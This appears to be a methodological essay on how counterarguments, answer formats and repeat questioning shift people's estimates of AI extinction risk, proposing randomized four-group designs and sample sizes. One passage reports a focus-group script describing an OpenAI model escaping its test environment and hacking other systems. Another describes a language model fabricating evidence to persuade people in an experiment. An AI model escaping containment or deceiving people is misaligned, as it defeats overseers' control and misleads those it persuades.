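Later work makes the pattern look less dependable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons that Daniel O'Keefe had collected in 1999, with about 20,000 participants. On average, two-sided and one-sided messages were equally persuasive, with a correlation of −0.002 between a message's form and its persuasiveness. That average combines messages that answer objections with messages that leave them unanswered, which have opposite effects. Outside advertising, the comparisons matched Allen's ranking. In advertising, answering objections made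 no clear difference, though few studies had tested it.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found that messages that raised objections without answering them were significantly less persuasive than one-sided messages. But the difference was small. No average correlation they calculated for a type of message or audience, or for a combination of two such conditions, was below −0.071, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. Results also varied widely between studies. For two-sided messages overall, they would expect the correlation in a new study to be between about −0.28 and +0.27.

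The gap in the AI Impacts survey looks far bigger than a seventh of a standard deviation. If people whose estimates rose count as +1, those whose estimates fell as −1 and everyone else as 0, the groups with and without counterarguments differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The comparison is rough, because most of the older studies measured attitudes and not the direction of a change, and the estimate from 40 people is very uncertain. Still, it suggests that either chance and other differences between the rounds exaggerated the gap, or AI Impacts' counterarguments had a larger effect than the objections in a typical two-sided message. The second possibility is plausible because a persuader who mentions an objection usually keeps it short and goes on arguing for their own side, whereas in the second species text the objections took up more space than the argument and came last.

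O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that these studies compare one form of message with another and don't measure how persuasive either is in absolute terms. A two-sided message can do worse than a one-sided message and still move people towards its conclusion. In the AI experiments' terms, the research supports a negative counterargument effect when objections go unanswered, but it doesn't show that people end up below baseline. Showing that would require a comparison with people who received no message, and O'Keefe and Hoeken left out meta-analyses that made only such comparisons.

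In his inoculation research, which began around 1960, William McGuire studied how to protect beliefs from attack. He chose beliefs that his participants had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. Some participants read reasons in favour of the belief, while others read a few objections with answers. When they later read a stronger attack, those who had seen answered objections held on to the belief better, much as a vaccine with a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. The protection extended to objections that the earlier text hadn't covered.

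McGuire's results suggest that people who have already seen objections to AI risk answered will lower their estimates less when they read further objections. Readers of a one-sided argument would lower theirs more, even if the argument had raised them more at first. Unanswered objections, like those in the AI Impacts survey, don't provide this protection. But McGuire tested beliefs such as the value of brushing one's teeth, and AI risk is different. Most people have heard both sides of it to some extent, and many never accepted that AI is dangerous, so there may be no settled belief to protect.

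Extinction estimates also differ from the attitudes, intentions and ratings of agreement that persuasion researchers mostly measure. With a median answer of 11%, estimates have far more room to rise than to fall, and many respondents have never thought about this probability before. Messages that answer an objection, omit it, or raise it without answering it probably rank in the same order for extinction estimates, but the older studies don't show how many percentage points each would move an estimate.

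## How answer formats and repeated questions move the numbers

People can change their stated probability without changing what they believe. For example, they may have forgotten their first number or inferred from the questionnaire that lower numbers are normal. Only some of these causes can lower a whole group's estimates. The others raise some people's estimates and lower other people's, which hides real effects but rarely looks like a reversal.

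### Text boxes, sliders and range buttons

Participants in the AI Impacts survey typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. The format seemed to make a big difference to their first answers and to how often they changed them. Answers given with a slider moved much more in both directions, which AI Impacts thinks is because it is hard to hit the same number again without remembering it. Grace and Young show the size of these differences only in charts. They also don't say whether they assigned the formats at random, so slider users may have differed from button users in other ways.

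Research on health surveys suggests that the answer format is another reason the numbers move. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to one of three formats for questions such as how likely they were to die within ten years or catch flu. One group typed a percentage, another clicked on a line from 0% to 100%, and the third clicked on a line that then magnified the area around their answer. Both line formats produced fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100% than typing did, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

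Many people who type 50% mean that they have no idea, not that they estimate the chance at one in two. Earlier research described by Bruine de Bruin and Carman suggests that the same people will pick almost any number when shown a line. If so, someone with no opinion about AI can type 50% both times, but on a slider has to pick an arbitrary point each time, and the two points may be far apart. Some of the movement in slider answers may therefore come from people who never had an estimate.

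This doesn't make sliders worse in general. In the Dutch survey, answers in all three formats were related to people's actual health and behaviour, and where the formats differed, the lines did slightly better. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way.

AI Impacts was surprised that people changed their answers about as often when they chose a range with a button as when they typed a number in a text box. A range as wide as 5–25% should hide many changes, since someone who goes from 6% to 24% presses the same button. But even a small change can cross a boundary between ranges, such as a drift from 4.9% to 5.1%. People also tend to type round numbers, which are easy to remember and repeat, so text boxes may record less accidental movement than expected.

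People who answered with buttons also gave substantially lower first answers. Young's explanation, which Grace accepts, is that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low probabilities more noticeable and more socially acceptable. Critics similarly complained that an early version of the magnified line, which enlarged the range from 0% to 1% for everyone, seemed to lower answers. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, researchers can avoid this by showing the enlarged range only to people who have already answered between 0% and 1% on an ordinary line.

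The ranges offered could also push answers up. At the Harvard event, at least four of the seven ranges started at 40% or higher, and only one was below 5%. Someone who took the middle of the list as a normal answer would have given a much higher number there than with AI Impacts' buttons. This may explain a little of the gap between the Harvard audience and other groups.

If people use the same buttons both times, a format that lowers their first answers should lower their second answers about equally, so it doesn't by itself cause a drop between the two. The format matters more for how far an estimate can fall, because someone who starts at 3% can drop by at most 3 points.

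### The same people at 2% and at one in 30 million

The largest known format effect on extinction estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the experts and superforecasters in its tournament. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explains how the graduates' answers changed when it asked them again in a different way.

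Participants first gave percentages. In the follow-up, they saw ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-2 chance of tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
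| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction fell from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, though nobody had argued that AI was safe. Reading about coins and lightning can hardly have changed respondents' beliefs about AI that much.

AI's share of the total extinction risk varied much less, at 40% in the first pair of medians and 50% in the second. Participants seem to have had a rough idea of how AI compared with other dangers but very little idea of what probability to give any of them.

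The institute changed two things at once, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from the examples and how much from writing odds. People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. With "1 in X", they can make the probability as small as they like, but the examples also suggested how small it should be. When the institute later removed the lowest examples, several participants chose the lowest one left. They may have been anchoring, or staying too close to a number they had just seen. Or they may have wanted to say that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, whatever the list contained.

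People can also use a fairly high number to mean "low". In the same interview, Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. If someone like Khan learned that other optimists say 1%, she might switch to 1% without becoming more optimistic.

The format may affect experts less than the public. An employee of the institute, commenting personally under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems right, but the effect on the public was so large that a smaller one could still matter. An effect a thousand times weaker would lower the AI experts' median from 3% to 0.005%, a factor of 600. Karger said in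 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the new format on experts.

There is no good reason to treat either set of answers as the public's true belief. Karger suspects that well-chosen examples would improve estimates of unlikely events, and his colleagues were testing this on questions with known answers, such as how often people die from lightning. Even if they find a better format, estimates of AI risk would still be much harder to check than estimates of lightning deaths.

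### An argument for risk that mentions a low number

In the AI Impacts survey, the argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven texts at raising estimates. It is also the only one of the ten arguments that includes a probability of extinction. Participants' first answers averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so most of them read an expert estimate lower than their own.

Suppose each reader moves a fifth of the way from their own estimate to 5%. Someone at 24% drops to 20.2% and someone at 11% drops to 9.8%, while someone at 2% rises to 2.6%. If the group's mean starts at 24%, it falls by 3.8 points. The average would fall even if readers had seen only an argument meant to show that AI is dangerous, with no counterargument.

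A reader who commented under AI Impacts' post offered this explanation with an extra step. The reader argued that the world would look quite different if the median person expected a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe, so people first give a higher probability than they really believe and then shift towards the experts' number. The Forecasting Research Institute's results make the first step plausible, but the second doesn't depend on it. People who sincerely believed the risk was 24% would also have a reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%.

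The reader remembered the text as giving "e.g. 5%", as AI Impacts' wiki does. If participants instead saw the range of 0.4% to 5% from AI Impacts' blog, it probably lowered their estimates more. A participant who started at 2% and moved a fifth of the way to 0.4% would end at about 1.7%, so even many people who started low would have lowered their estimates.

The argument may still have worked as intended. A 5% chance of extinction is a good reason to worry, and another reader of AI Impacts' list noticed that this argument "clearly isn't trying to argue that it's likely". Someone could finish reading it convinced that the danger is real and needs attention, and still lower their estimate from 20% to 10%. This would look like a failure in a survey that measures only the change in probability. If AI Impacts used the 10% median from its latest survey of researchers instead of 5%, the text would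 lower estimates much less.

Readers can move towards the experts' number because they sensibly treat it as evidence, or merely because they saw a number, which is called anchoring. Showing them the counterargument to this text, that most of these experts haven't shown any skill at forecasting, would help to distinguish the two. If the counterargument is effective, readers who started above 5% and lowered their estimate because they trusted the experts should raise it again, back towards their first answer. Readers who were only anchored would probably stay near 5%.

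Anchoring is a good explanation for this argument's poor ranking, but not for the drop in estimates in the round with counterarguments. Only about four of those 40 people would have read the text on expert opinion. Even if all four lowered their estimates because of it, another 17 people lowered theirs after reading something else.

### Asking the same question twice

Forgetting the first answer, like missing it on a slider, mostly adds noise. If nothing has changed between the two questions and people make the same kinds of mistakes both times, nobody could tell from the answers which set came first. In a large group, rises and falls must then be about equally common, and the average change must be close to zero.

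A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* similarly wrote that someone's estimates naturally vary from one occasion to the next, but that a strong trend in one direction is a sign of bias.

This kind of noise also causes regression toward the mean. An unusually high answer is often high partly by accident, so the same person's next answer will tend to be lower. For example, if everyone believes the risk is 20% but answers 10%, 20% or 30% at random each time, people who first answer 30% will tend to give a lower number the second time.

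| First answer | Average second answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Everyone | 20% | 0 |

When people answer the same question twice, high first answers tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, but this regression toward the mean doesn't change the group's average. It can't explain a fall in the average across all participants in the AI Impacts survey unless the researchers chose people for their high first answers, and nothing suggests that they did. Someone who looked only at the participants who started high could still mistake it for a real change of opinion.

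This makes two other explanations harder to test. People may anchor on the experts' 5%, or they may give extra weight to whatever they read last. Under either explanation, the highest first answers should fall the most, but they would also do so if the answers were noisy. A large drop among people who started at 60% is therefore evidence for either explanation only if it is larger than the drop among similar people who read a different text.

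A group's average can fall if people understand the task differently the second time. Suppose 10 people out of 40 first type 50% because they have no idea. After reading a page about AI, they try to estimate the probability and answer 15%. The group's mean falls by nearly 9 points, and ten people count as having lowered their estimate, although none of them became less worried. The same shift should have happened in the main round, where people also read about AI between their two answers. It could explain the difference between the rounds only if many more of the first 40 people typed their answers, or if the counterarguments made people think harder about the number.

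A person's second answer may be no more accurate than the first. Karger says researchers don't yet know whether people estimate small probabilities more accurately off the cuff or after careful thought.

People who want to please the researcher can also shift a whole group's estimates in whichever direction they think the researcher prefers, and they may not notice they are doing it. The same commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* had twice unintentionally given uncharacteristically low probabilities for transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) within ten years, when talking to people who might find high numbers off-putting. Unlike a bad memory, the wish to please could lower estimates in the round with counterarguments and raise them in the main round.

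The wish to seem consistent makes people less likely to change their answers. A person who remembers saying 20% may repeat it to avoid looking gullible or careless, even if the argument has made them more worried. In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same answer twice. Some of them may have hidden a real change, in which case the average rise of 1.3 points is too low. This wish could also make a fall look smaller, but it can't easily create one. It could create a misleading difference between two groups if one group remembered their first answers more easily, as people who typed round numbers probably did.

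### How the choice of average changes the result

To average answers given as ranges, researchers also have to choose a single number for each range. For a 5–25% button, the midpoint is 15%, but the geometric mean, which AI Impacts roughly used, is 11.2%. For a 1–5% button, the midpoint is 3% and the geometric mean is 2.2%. Someone who switches from the lower button to the higher one therefore counts as rising by 12 points using midpoints or 8.9 using geometric means. If 10 people out of 100 did this and nobody else changed their answer, the average would rise by 1.2 points using midpoints or 0.9 using geometric means.

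The choice between the midpoint and the geometric mean matters less for narrow or high ranges. The Harvard study used midpoints, which put 40–60% at 50%, while the geometric mean would have put it at 49%. The geometric mean doesn't work for "less than 1%" because that range starts at zero, and the geometric mean of zero and any other number is zero. An analyst would have to invent a lower limit above zero.

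One large change can also shift the mean of a small group a lot. About four people read each text alongside its counterarguments, and in a group of four, the participant who went from 26% to 0% would lower the mean by 6.5 points. The median is less sensitive because it depends on which side of the middle each answer falls, not how far away it is. For the same reason, real changes in answers that were already far from the middle may not affect it.

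Researchers can also measure change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that equally strong evidence always produces an equal change. For example, evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises a 2% estimate to 3% and a 50% estimate to 60%. The second change is ten times as large in percentage points, but both are about 0.41 in log-odds. The average change in percentage points therefore depends heavily on people near 50%, while the average in log-odds gives more weight to people near zero.

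An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds. An analyst could replace it with a small number, but the result depends on which one. For the person who went from 26% to 0%, log-odds fall by 5.9 if the zero is replaced with 0.1%, and by 12.8 if it is replaced with 0.0001%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of forecasts from the tournament, leaves zeros out of its averages. This is a reasonable way to describe a set of forecasts, but in a before-and-after study it could remove the people whose estimates fell to zero.

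Five invented answers are enough to make the measures disagree.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Person 2 | 5% | 3% |
| Person 3 | 10% | 10% |
| Person 4 | 20% | 15% |
| Person 5 | 60% | 80% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 21.6% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Average log-odds, converted back to a probability | 10.5% | 8.0% |

The mean rose by 2.4 points, the median stayed the same and the average log-odds fell. Three people lowered their estimate and one raised it. A researcher could use the same answers to report that the text increased, decreased or didn't change people's stated probability.

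The tournament's forecasts show the same problem in real data. At the start, when participants answered privately, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6. But the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times, and the gap in log-odds shrank by only 18%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that anyone who cares only about ratios won't see much convergence. He also warned against reading too much into the statistical significance of the change, partly because participants didn't make their forecasts independently. Karger and colleagues concluded that neither side materially moved the other, which is easier to defend in ratios than in percentage points.

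## Designs that separate the two effects

AI Impacts tested its explanation for the fall in estimates by rerunning its survey without the counterarguments, but other differences between the rounds could also have changed the result.

Message testers face the same problem. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that heard a script about AI risk. The first version based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from people who run AI companies, and conservatives weren't convinced. The second described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect". But Engagious had also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that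 AI risk sounds like science fiction, and either change could have contributed to the effect.

Researchers can avoid this problem by running a single round and randomly choosing who sees the counterarguments.

### Four groups

Giving counterarguments to a randomly chosen half of the participants would measure the effect of the counterarguments but not show why it occurs. To find out why, researchers need four groups: one reads neither text, one reads only the argument, one reads only the counterargument, and one reads both. In an invented example of this design, the counterargument-only group gives a mean probability of 17%.

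| | No counterargument | Counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | Y(0,0) = 20% | Y(0,1) = 17% |
| Argument | Y(1,0) = 26% | Y(1,1) = 15% |

The four means give these effects, in percentage points:

- Argument effect: 26 − 20 = +6
- Counterargument effect: 15 − 26 = −11
- Combined effect: 15 − 20 = −5
- Effect of the counterargument on people who haven't read the argument: 17 − 20 = −3
- Effect of the argument on people who also read the counterargument: 15 − 17 = −2

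The argument raises estimates by 6 points when people read it alone, but lowers them by 2 points among people who also read the counterargument. The interaction measures how much one text changes the effect of the other:

Interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 15 − 26 − 17 + 20 = −8

If the texts had acted independently, people who read both would have had a mean of 20 + 6 − 3 = 23%. Their actual mean was 8 points lower.

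The counterargument-only group helps distinguish between explanations for a reversal that predict the same results in the other three groups. All three rows below have an argument effect of +6, a counterargument effect of −11 and a combined effect of −5.

| Why estimates fall below baseline | Y(0,0) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counterargument gives strong separate evidence of safety | 20% | 26% | 9% | 15% | 0 |
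| It undercuts an argument that many people had already counted | 20% | 26% | 15% | 15% | −6 |
| It makes the argument look so weak that people infer there is no better one | 20% | 26% | 20% | 15% | −11 |

A counterargument that offers separate evidence of safety should lower people's estimates whether or not they have read the argument. If the counterargument completely undercuts the argument, people who read both should give the same estimates as people who read only the counterargument, because the argument no longer affects their estimates. If people are reacting to a weak argument, the counterargument should have little effect until they have seen that argument. Real results would probably be a mixture, as in the first example.

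Small interactions are harder to interpret because their size depends on the scale. Suppose someone starts at 11%, an argument multiplies their odds by 1.5 and a counterargument halves them. Their estimate would be 15.6% after the argument, 5.8% after the counterargument and 8.5% after both. The interaction is about −2 percentage points, but it is zero in log-odds because each text multiplies the odds by the same amount with or without the other. Researchers should choose their main scale before they see the results, and report the other one too.

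### A counterargument without its argument

Many counterarguments make little sense without the arguments they answer. For example, one in the AI Impacts list is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly come to dominate them. Someone who hasn't read the second species argument wouldn't see how this relates to AI. If their estimate stayed the same, it might only be because they hadn't understood the text.

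Researchers could add an opening sentence: "Some people think AI will dominate humans because it will be more intelligent." This gives readers a short version of the argument, which may raise their estimates, so another group could read only that sentence. The difference between this group's estimates and those of the group that also reads about the elephants would be the effect of the counterargument on people who know only the gist of the argument.

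Opposing counterarguments are easier to test because people can understand them without seeing the argument they oppose. For example, "People could track which AI systems are trustworthy" makes sense to someone who hasn't read an argument that people will lose control by handing decisions to machines. For undercutting counterarguments, Y(0,1) depends heavily on how many people have already heard the argument, since those people can recognise what the objection is about.

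To check this, researchers could ask participants which arguments they know. Asking just before the experiment would remind people of the arguments, while asking afterwards would let the texts influence their answers. A separate survey a week earlier that also asked about several other subjects would reduce both problems.

A counterargument can also raise estimates by itself. Someone who had never imagined machines taking over might become more worried after reading an explanation of why they won't. Researchers could miss this effect if no group in the experiment reads only the counterargument.

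### Irrelevant texts and matching instructions

The second species argument takes about 55 words and its counterarguments about 95. If one group reads 55 words and another 150, the second group also spends longer reading and has more time to forget its first answer. Irrelevant text can make up the difference. Everyone would read 150 words:

| Group | First 55 words | Next 95 words |
|---|---|---|
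| Neither | Irrelevant text | Irrelevant text |
| Argument only | Argument | Irrelevant text |
| Counterargument only | Irrelevant text | Counterarguments |
| Both | Argument | Counterarguments |

The group that reads only irrelevant text shows how much answers drift between the two questions. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) used a similar control. Some participants talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed, while the control group talked with it about an unrelated topic.

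The irrelevant text shouldn't be about AI, because even a neutral text about AI might change what people picture when they answer. A separate group could read a neutral description of very advanced AI that gives no reason to think it dangerous. If the description raised estimates as much as an argument did, the argument may have worked mainly by showing people what the question was about.

Clearer questions would also help, because they would leave less for an argument to clarify. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested specifying how capable AI becomes and by when, and stating that regulation doesn't change substantially before then.

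The music text in the AI Impacts survey tests something else, because the introduction presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Comparing responses to the text with and without that introduction would show how much the label matters. Researchers could also test the label "counterarguments" by printing irrelevant text under it. If estimates fell about as much as they do with real counterarguments, people would be responding to the presentation rather than the reasons.

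Instructions can also suggest which answer the researchers expect. University of Maryland (2025) began a survey on AI policy by telling everyone they would see arguments for and against each policy. Researchers studying extinction risk could tell all groups that a computer will randomly choose which texts they read. Participants would then have less reason to treat the counterarguments as the researchers' own opinion, or to assume they had read the best available argument. But the notice would also remind people in the argument-only group that objections exist, which could reduce the argument effect. Giving the notice to a random half of each group would show how much difference it makes.

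### Adding a reply

The reader of the AI Impacts post who proposed printing a response after each counterargument also hoped the responses would help people understand the argument more fully.

The simplest test is to give everyone the argument and the counterargument, then randomly show them either a reply to the counterargument or an irrelevant text of the same length. If the reply raises estimates, it may do so only because people read another worrying text last. A third group should therefore read a new argument for AI risk that doesn't address the counterargument. If the reply and the new argument raise estimates equally, answering the counterargument has no additional effect. If only the reply raises them, the counterargument had probably been lowering estimates.

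Another commenter, who claimed some knowledge of the psychology of argumentation, expected back-and-forth exchanges to have a significant effect and suggested debates between language models. These would be closer to live discussions such as the Harvard event, but each participant would see a different exchange. Written replies may be good enough to start with, since Argyle et al. (2025) found that interactive messages from a language model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial US political issues.

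### Changing the order and type of counterargument

Researchers can test whether people give too much weight to what they read last by showing the counterargument first to half of the group that reads both texts. If order alone caused the reversal, this half's estimates should end above baseline, because they read the argument last. If their estimates end below it, there must be another cause.

A clear order effect could arise either because the last text is fresh in people's minds or because they assume that writers end with their own view. Telling some participants that a computer chose the order would help to separate these explanations, because they would then have no reason to treat the order as a hint about the writer's view.

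Researchers can compare undercutting and opposing counterarguments by writing one of each for the same argument. For example, one argument is that people will lose control by handing most decisions to more competent machines. The undercutting counterargument could be that this assumes, without support, that people can't take those decisions back. The opposing one could be that people would track which systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users. The two should be equally long and clear.

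Before the main experiment, other readers who haven't seen the argument should judge whether each counterargument gives a reason to expect things to go well. If many say the undercutting one does, it isn't a clean test of undercutting. In the main experiment, the undercutting text should have little effect on the estimates of people who are new to the argument, whereas the opposing text should lower them. If both texts lower these estimates equally far below baseline, the participants may be treating any successful objection as evidence of safety.

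### Asking once, and asking again later

Researchers can test whether giving a first estimate affects the second by asking some people for an estimate only after they have read the texts. If these people's estimates are also below baseline after they read both texts, the reversal doesn't depend on answering beforehand.

People who answer only once, after reading, don't need a separate baseline group. Everyone in the other groups answers before reading anything, and those first answers serve as the baseline. But with only one answer per person, researchers can't subtract an earlier answer from a later one, so large differences between people remain in the data.

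A follow-up a few weeks later would show whether the changes last. If people lowered their estimates because of the page layout, or because they had briefly forgotten about other routes to extinction, their estimates should drift back once they stop looking at the text. A real change of mind should last longer, though people forget good reasons too. Some may remember the argument but forget the objection, so an estimate that the objection lowered on the first day could be higher again a month later.

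The group that reads irrelevant text must also answer the follow-up. Otherwise, if a major AI incident during those weeks raised everyone's estimates, researchers could mistake the increase for a delayed effect of the argument. They should also check whether all groups return at similar rates, since people annoyed by the argument may be less willing to come back.

### Using many arguments of similar quality

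Adding more readers can't make up for testing only one pair of texts. Suppose the true counterargument effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual readers' changes have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Pairs of texts | Readers per group | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 500 | 1.3 points |
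| 20 | 500 | 1.2 points |

With a single pair, recruiting ten times as many readers barely improves the estimate. Spreading the original 500 in each group over ten pairs cuts the standard error by more than half, even though only 50 of them read each pair. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx spread their participants even more thinly. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with language models, an average of about 63 people per proposal.

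The arguments and counterarguments should be similar in quality, because pairing a weak argument with an excellent counterargument can easily produce a reversal. Believers in AI risk could write the arguments and sceptics the counterarguments. Both sides would have the same length limits and could improve their texts after seeing the other side's. A language model could then edit the texts into a common style, as Hoes and Gilardi did with their headlines.

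Ratings are a poor way to match the texts, since participants in the AI Impacts survey rated even the music text about as highly as real arguments. The four-group experiment is better because it measures how much each text changes people's estimates when they read it alone. Researchers can then check whether reversals still occur in pairs where the argument alone raises estimates about as much as the counterargument alone lowers them.

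### How many participants each comparison needs

The number of people required depends mainly on how much individual answers vary and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size, the formula for comparing two equal groups is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ effect²

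The table assumes a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points.

| Comparison | 1.3-point effect | 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 2,090 per group, 4,180 in total | 140 per group, 280 in total |
| Interaction between four groups | 4,180 per group, 16,720 in total | 280 per group, 1,130 in total |

The 1.3-point figure is the average rise in the main round of the AI Impacts survey. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many people per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the estimate combines the random error of four means instead of two. There are also four groups instead of two, so the study needs four times as many people in total.

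Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 each for a task that took 38 minutes on average. At that rate per participant, detecting a 5-point interaction would cost about $19,000 in payments, and a 1.3-point interaction about $276,000. Reading 150 words takes far less time, so the cost could be much lower.

The 15-point standard deviation is a guess. It would be about right for the main round if everyone who changed their answer had moved by 26 points. If they had instead risen by 14 points or fallen by 10, the standard deviation would have been only about 7 points, and detecting a 1.3-point difference would take about 490 people per group. For people who answer only once, 23 points is more realistic, since that was the standard deviation among researchers in 2023. Two such groups would need about 330 people each to detect a 5-point difference. If 1,200 others had already given a first answer,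 those answers could serve as the baseline, and it would be enough to add about 190 people who answer only once, after reading the counterarguments.

If AI Impacts had randomly shown the counterarguments to half of its 500 participants, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.8 points, given a standard deviation of 15 points. A difference in the share of people who lowered their estimates would have been even easier to detect. In the survey, 52.5% of people lowered their estimate with counterarguments and 15% did without them. Detecting a gap that large takes only about 25 people per group, and detecting one half as large takes about 80. Researchers should plan for the smaller gap, because surprising results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect.

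A follow-up needs more people. If half of a 5-point effect remains after a month, researchers need about 565 people per group to answer again to detect the remaining 2.5 points. If a third of participants don't return, researchers have to recruit about 850 per group.

Every added group also means more comparisons and more chances of a false positive. If none of the texts has any effect, the chance of at least one false positive in ten independent tests at the 5% level is 40%. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming a few main comparisons in advance. If they need all ten, a threshold of 0.5% for each test keeps the overall chance below 5%, but detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 240 people per group instead of 140.

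### A reversal in beliefs about conspiracies

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for part of this design. It reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to talk with a language model that argued either for or against the theory.

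The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. The model raised belief in the theory by an average of 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

Everyone who had heard the case for the theory was then told that the AI might have misled them, and took a short test on whether they had understood this. In a second conversation, an AI with access to the first conversation corrected the false claims made in it. Belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. These figures don't add up exactly, perhaps because they come from different calculations. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief first rose by 11.9 points but ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

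This is a reversal in the average, which the published counts from the AI Impacts survey don't establish. However, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone who had heard the case for the theory, so no group gave a third rating without a correction. They also had no group that skipped the conversation or discussed something else. The fall below the starting level could therefore be partly due to drift or a wish to please the researchers. Because the study selected people by their first rating, regression toward the mean could also have moved the group's average. Random assignment makes drift equal in both groups, so it can't explain the gap of nearly 26 points between them after the first conversation.

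The people who heard only the case against the theory are a rough substitute for a counterargument-only group. Measured from the starting ratings, the first experiment gives these means:

- Neither: 0, assuming no drift
- Argument only: +13.7
- Counterargument only: −12.1
- Both: −5.8

The interaction is −5.8 − 13.7 + 12.1 + 0 = −7.4 points, so the case against the theory seems to have lowered belief more among people who had just heard the case for it. But people who heard both sides still ended about 6 points higher than people who heard only the case against. So the case for the theory doesn't seem to have backfired, which would have happened if people had inferred from its failure that no better case existed.

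Costello and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and its serious weakness is that the correction was a different conversation from the one against the theory. The correction targeted specific false claims and included an admission that an AI had given people misleading information, which is an unusually strong reason to dismiss what it had said. Nobody told participants in the AI Impacts survey that the argument they had just read was deceptive, so the size of the fall in the conspiracy experiments is a poor guide to how far ordinary counterarguments would lower estimates of extinction risk.

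The third experiment shows why both sides should follow the same rules of evidence. Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate claims, whichever side it argued. Arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by only 4.8 points, while arguments against them lowered it by 11.2, nearly as much as before. In the first experiment, an automated fact-checker had rated the claims for the theories 70 out of 100 for accuracy on average, compared with 79 for the claims against. With the new instruction, the averages were 90 and 91.

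An experiment on AI risk could use the same conversations and add the missing groups. After an AI argued that extinction was likely, a random third of participants would hear counterarguments, another third would hear counterarguments with replies, and the rest would discuss something unrelated. Everyone would then estimate the probability of extinction again. Since serious researchers disagree about AI risk, experimenters would not have to tell participants that either side was false. They could wait until after the final estimate to discuss what each group had missed.

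### How close existing studies come

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people saw counterarguments to AI risk and then asked them for a probability of extinction. The nearest evidence comes from polls on AI policy. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI research, using three different wordings. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and was 60% with the wording that included a short statement of opposition. The statement seems to have made little difference, although differences between the samples could have hidden an effect unless YouGov assigned the wordings at random.

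Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in a poll of 2,444 US adults that April. The question mentioned that "some" technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause and that others disagreed, and 51% of respondents supported a pause. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. The polls also used different samples, so comparing them is like comparing the AI Impacts rounds.

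The University of Maryland has shown people arguments for and against proposals to regulate AI that makes important decisions about people's lives. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, while 77% to 84% found the arguments for it convincing. Many people must therefore have found both sides convincing, so asking whether a counterargument is convincing doesn't show how far it changes anyone's mind. Comparing people who saw both sides with people who saw only one would show this.

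None of the studies below has all four groups. "One condition" means that the study didn't compare any of the four.

| Study | Neither text | Argument only | Counterargument only | Both | Random assignment | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | No, only a control argument | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate round | Not between rounds | Probability |
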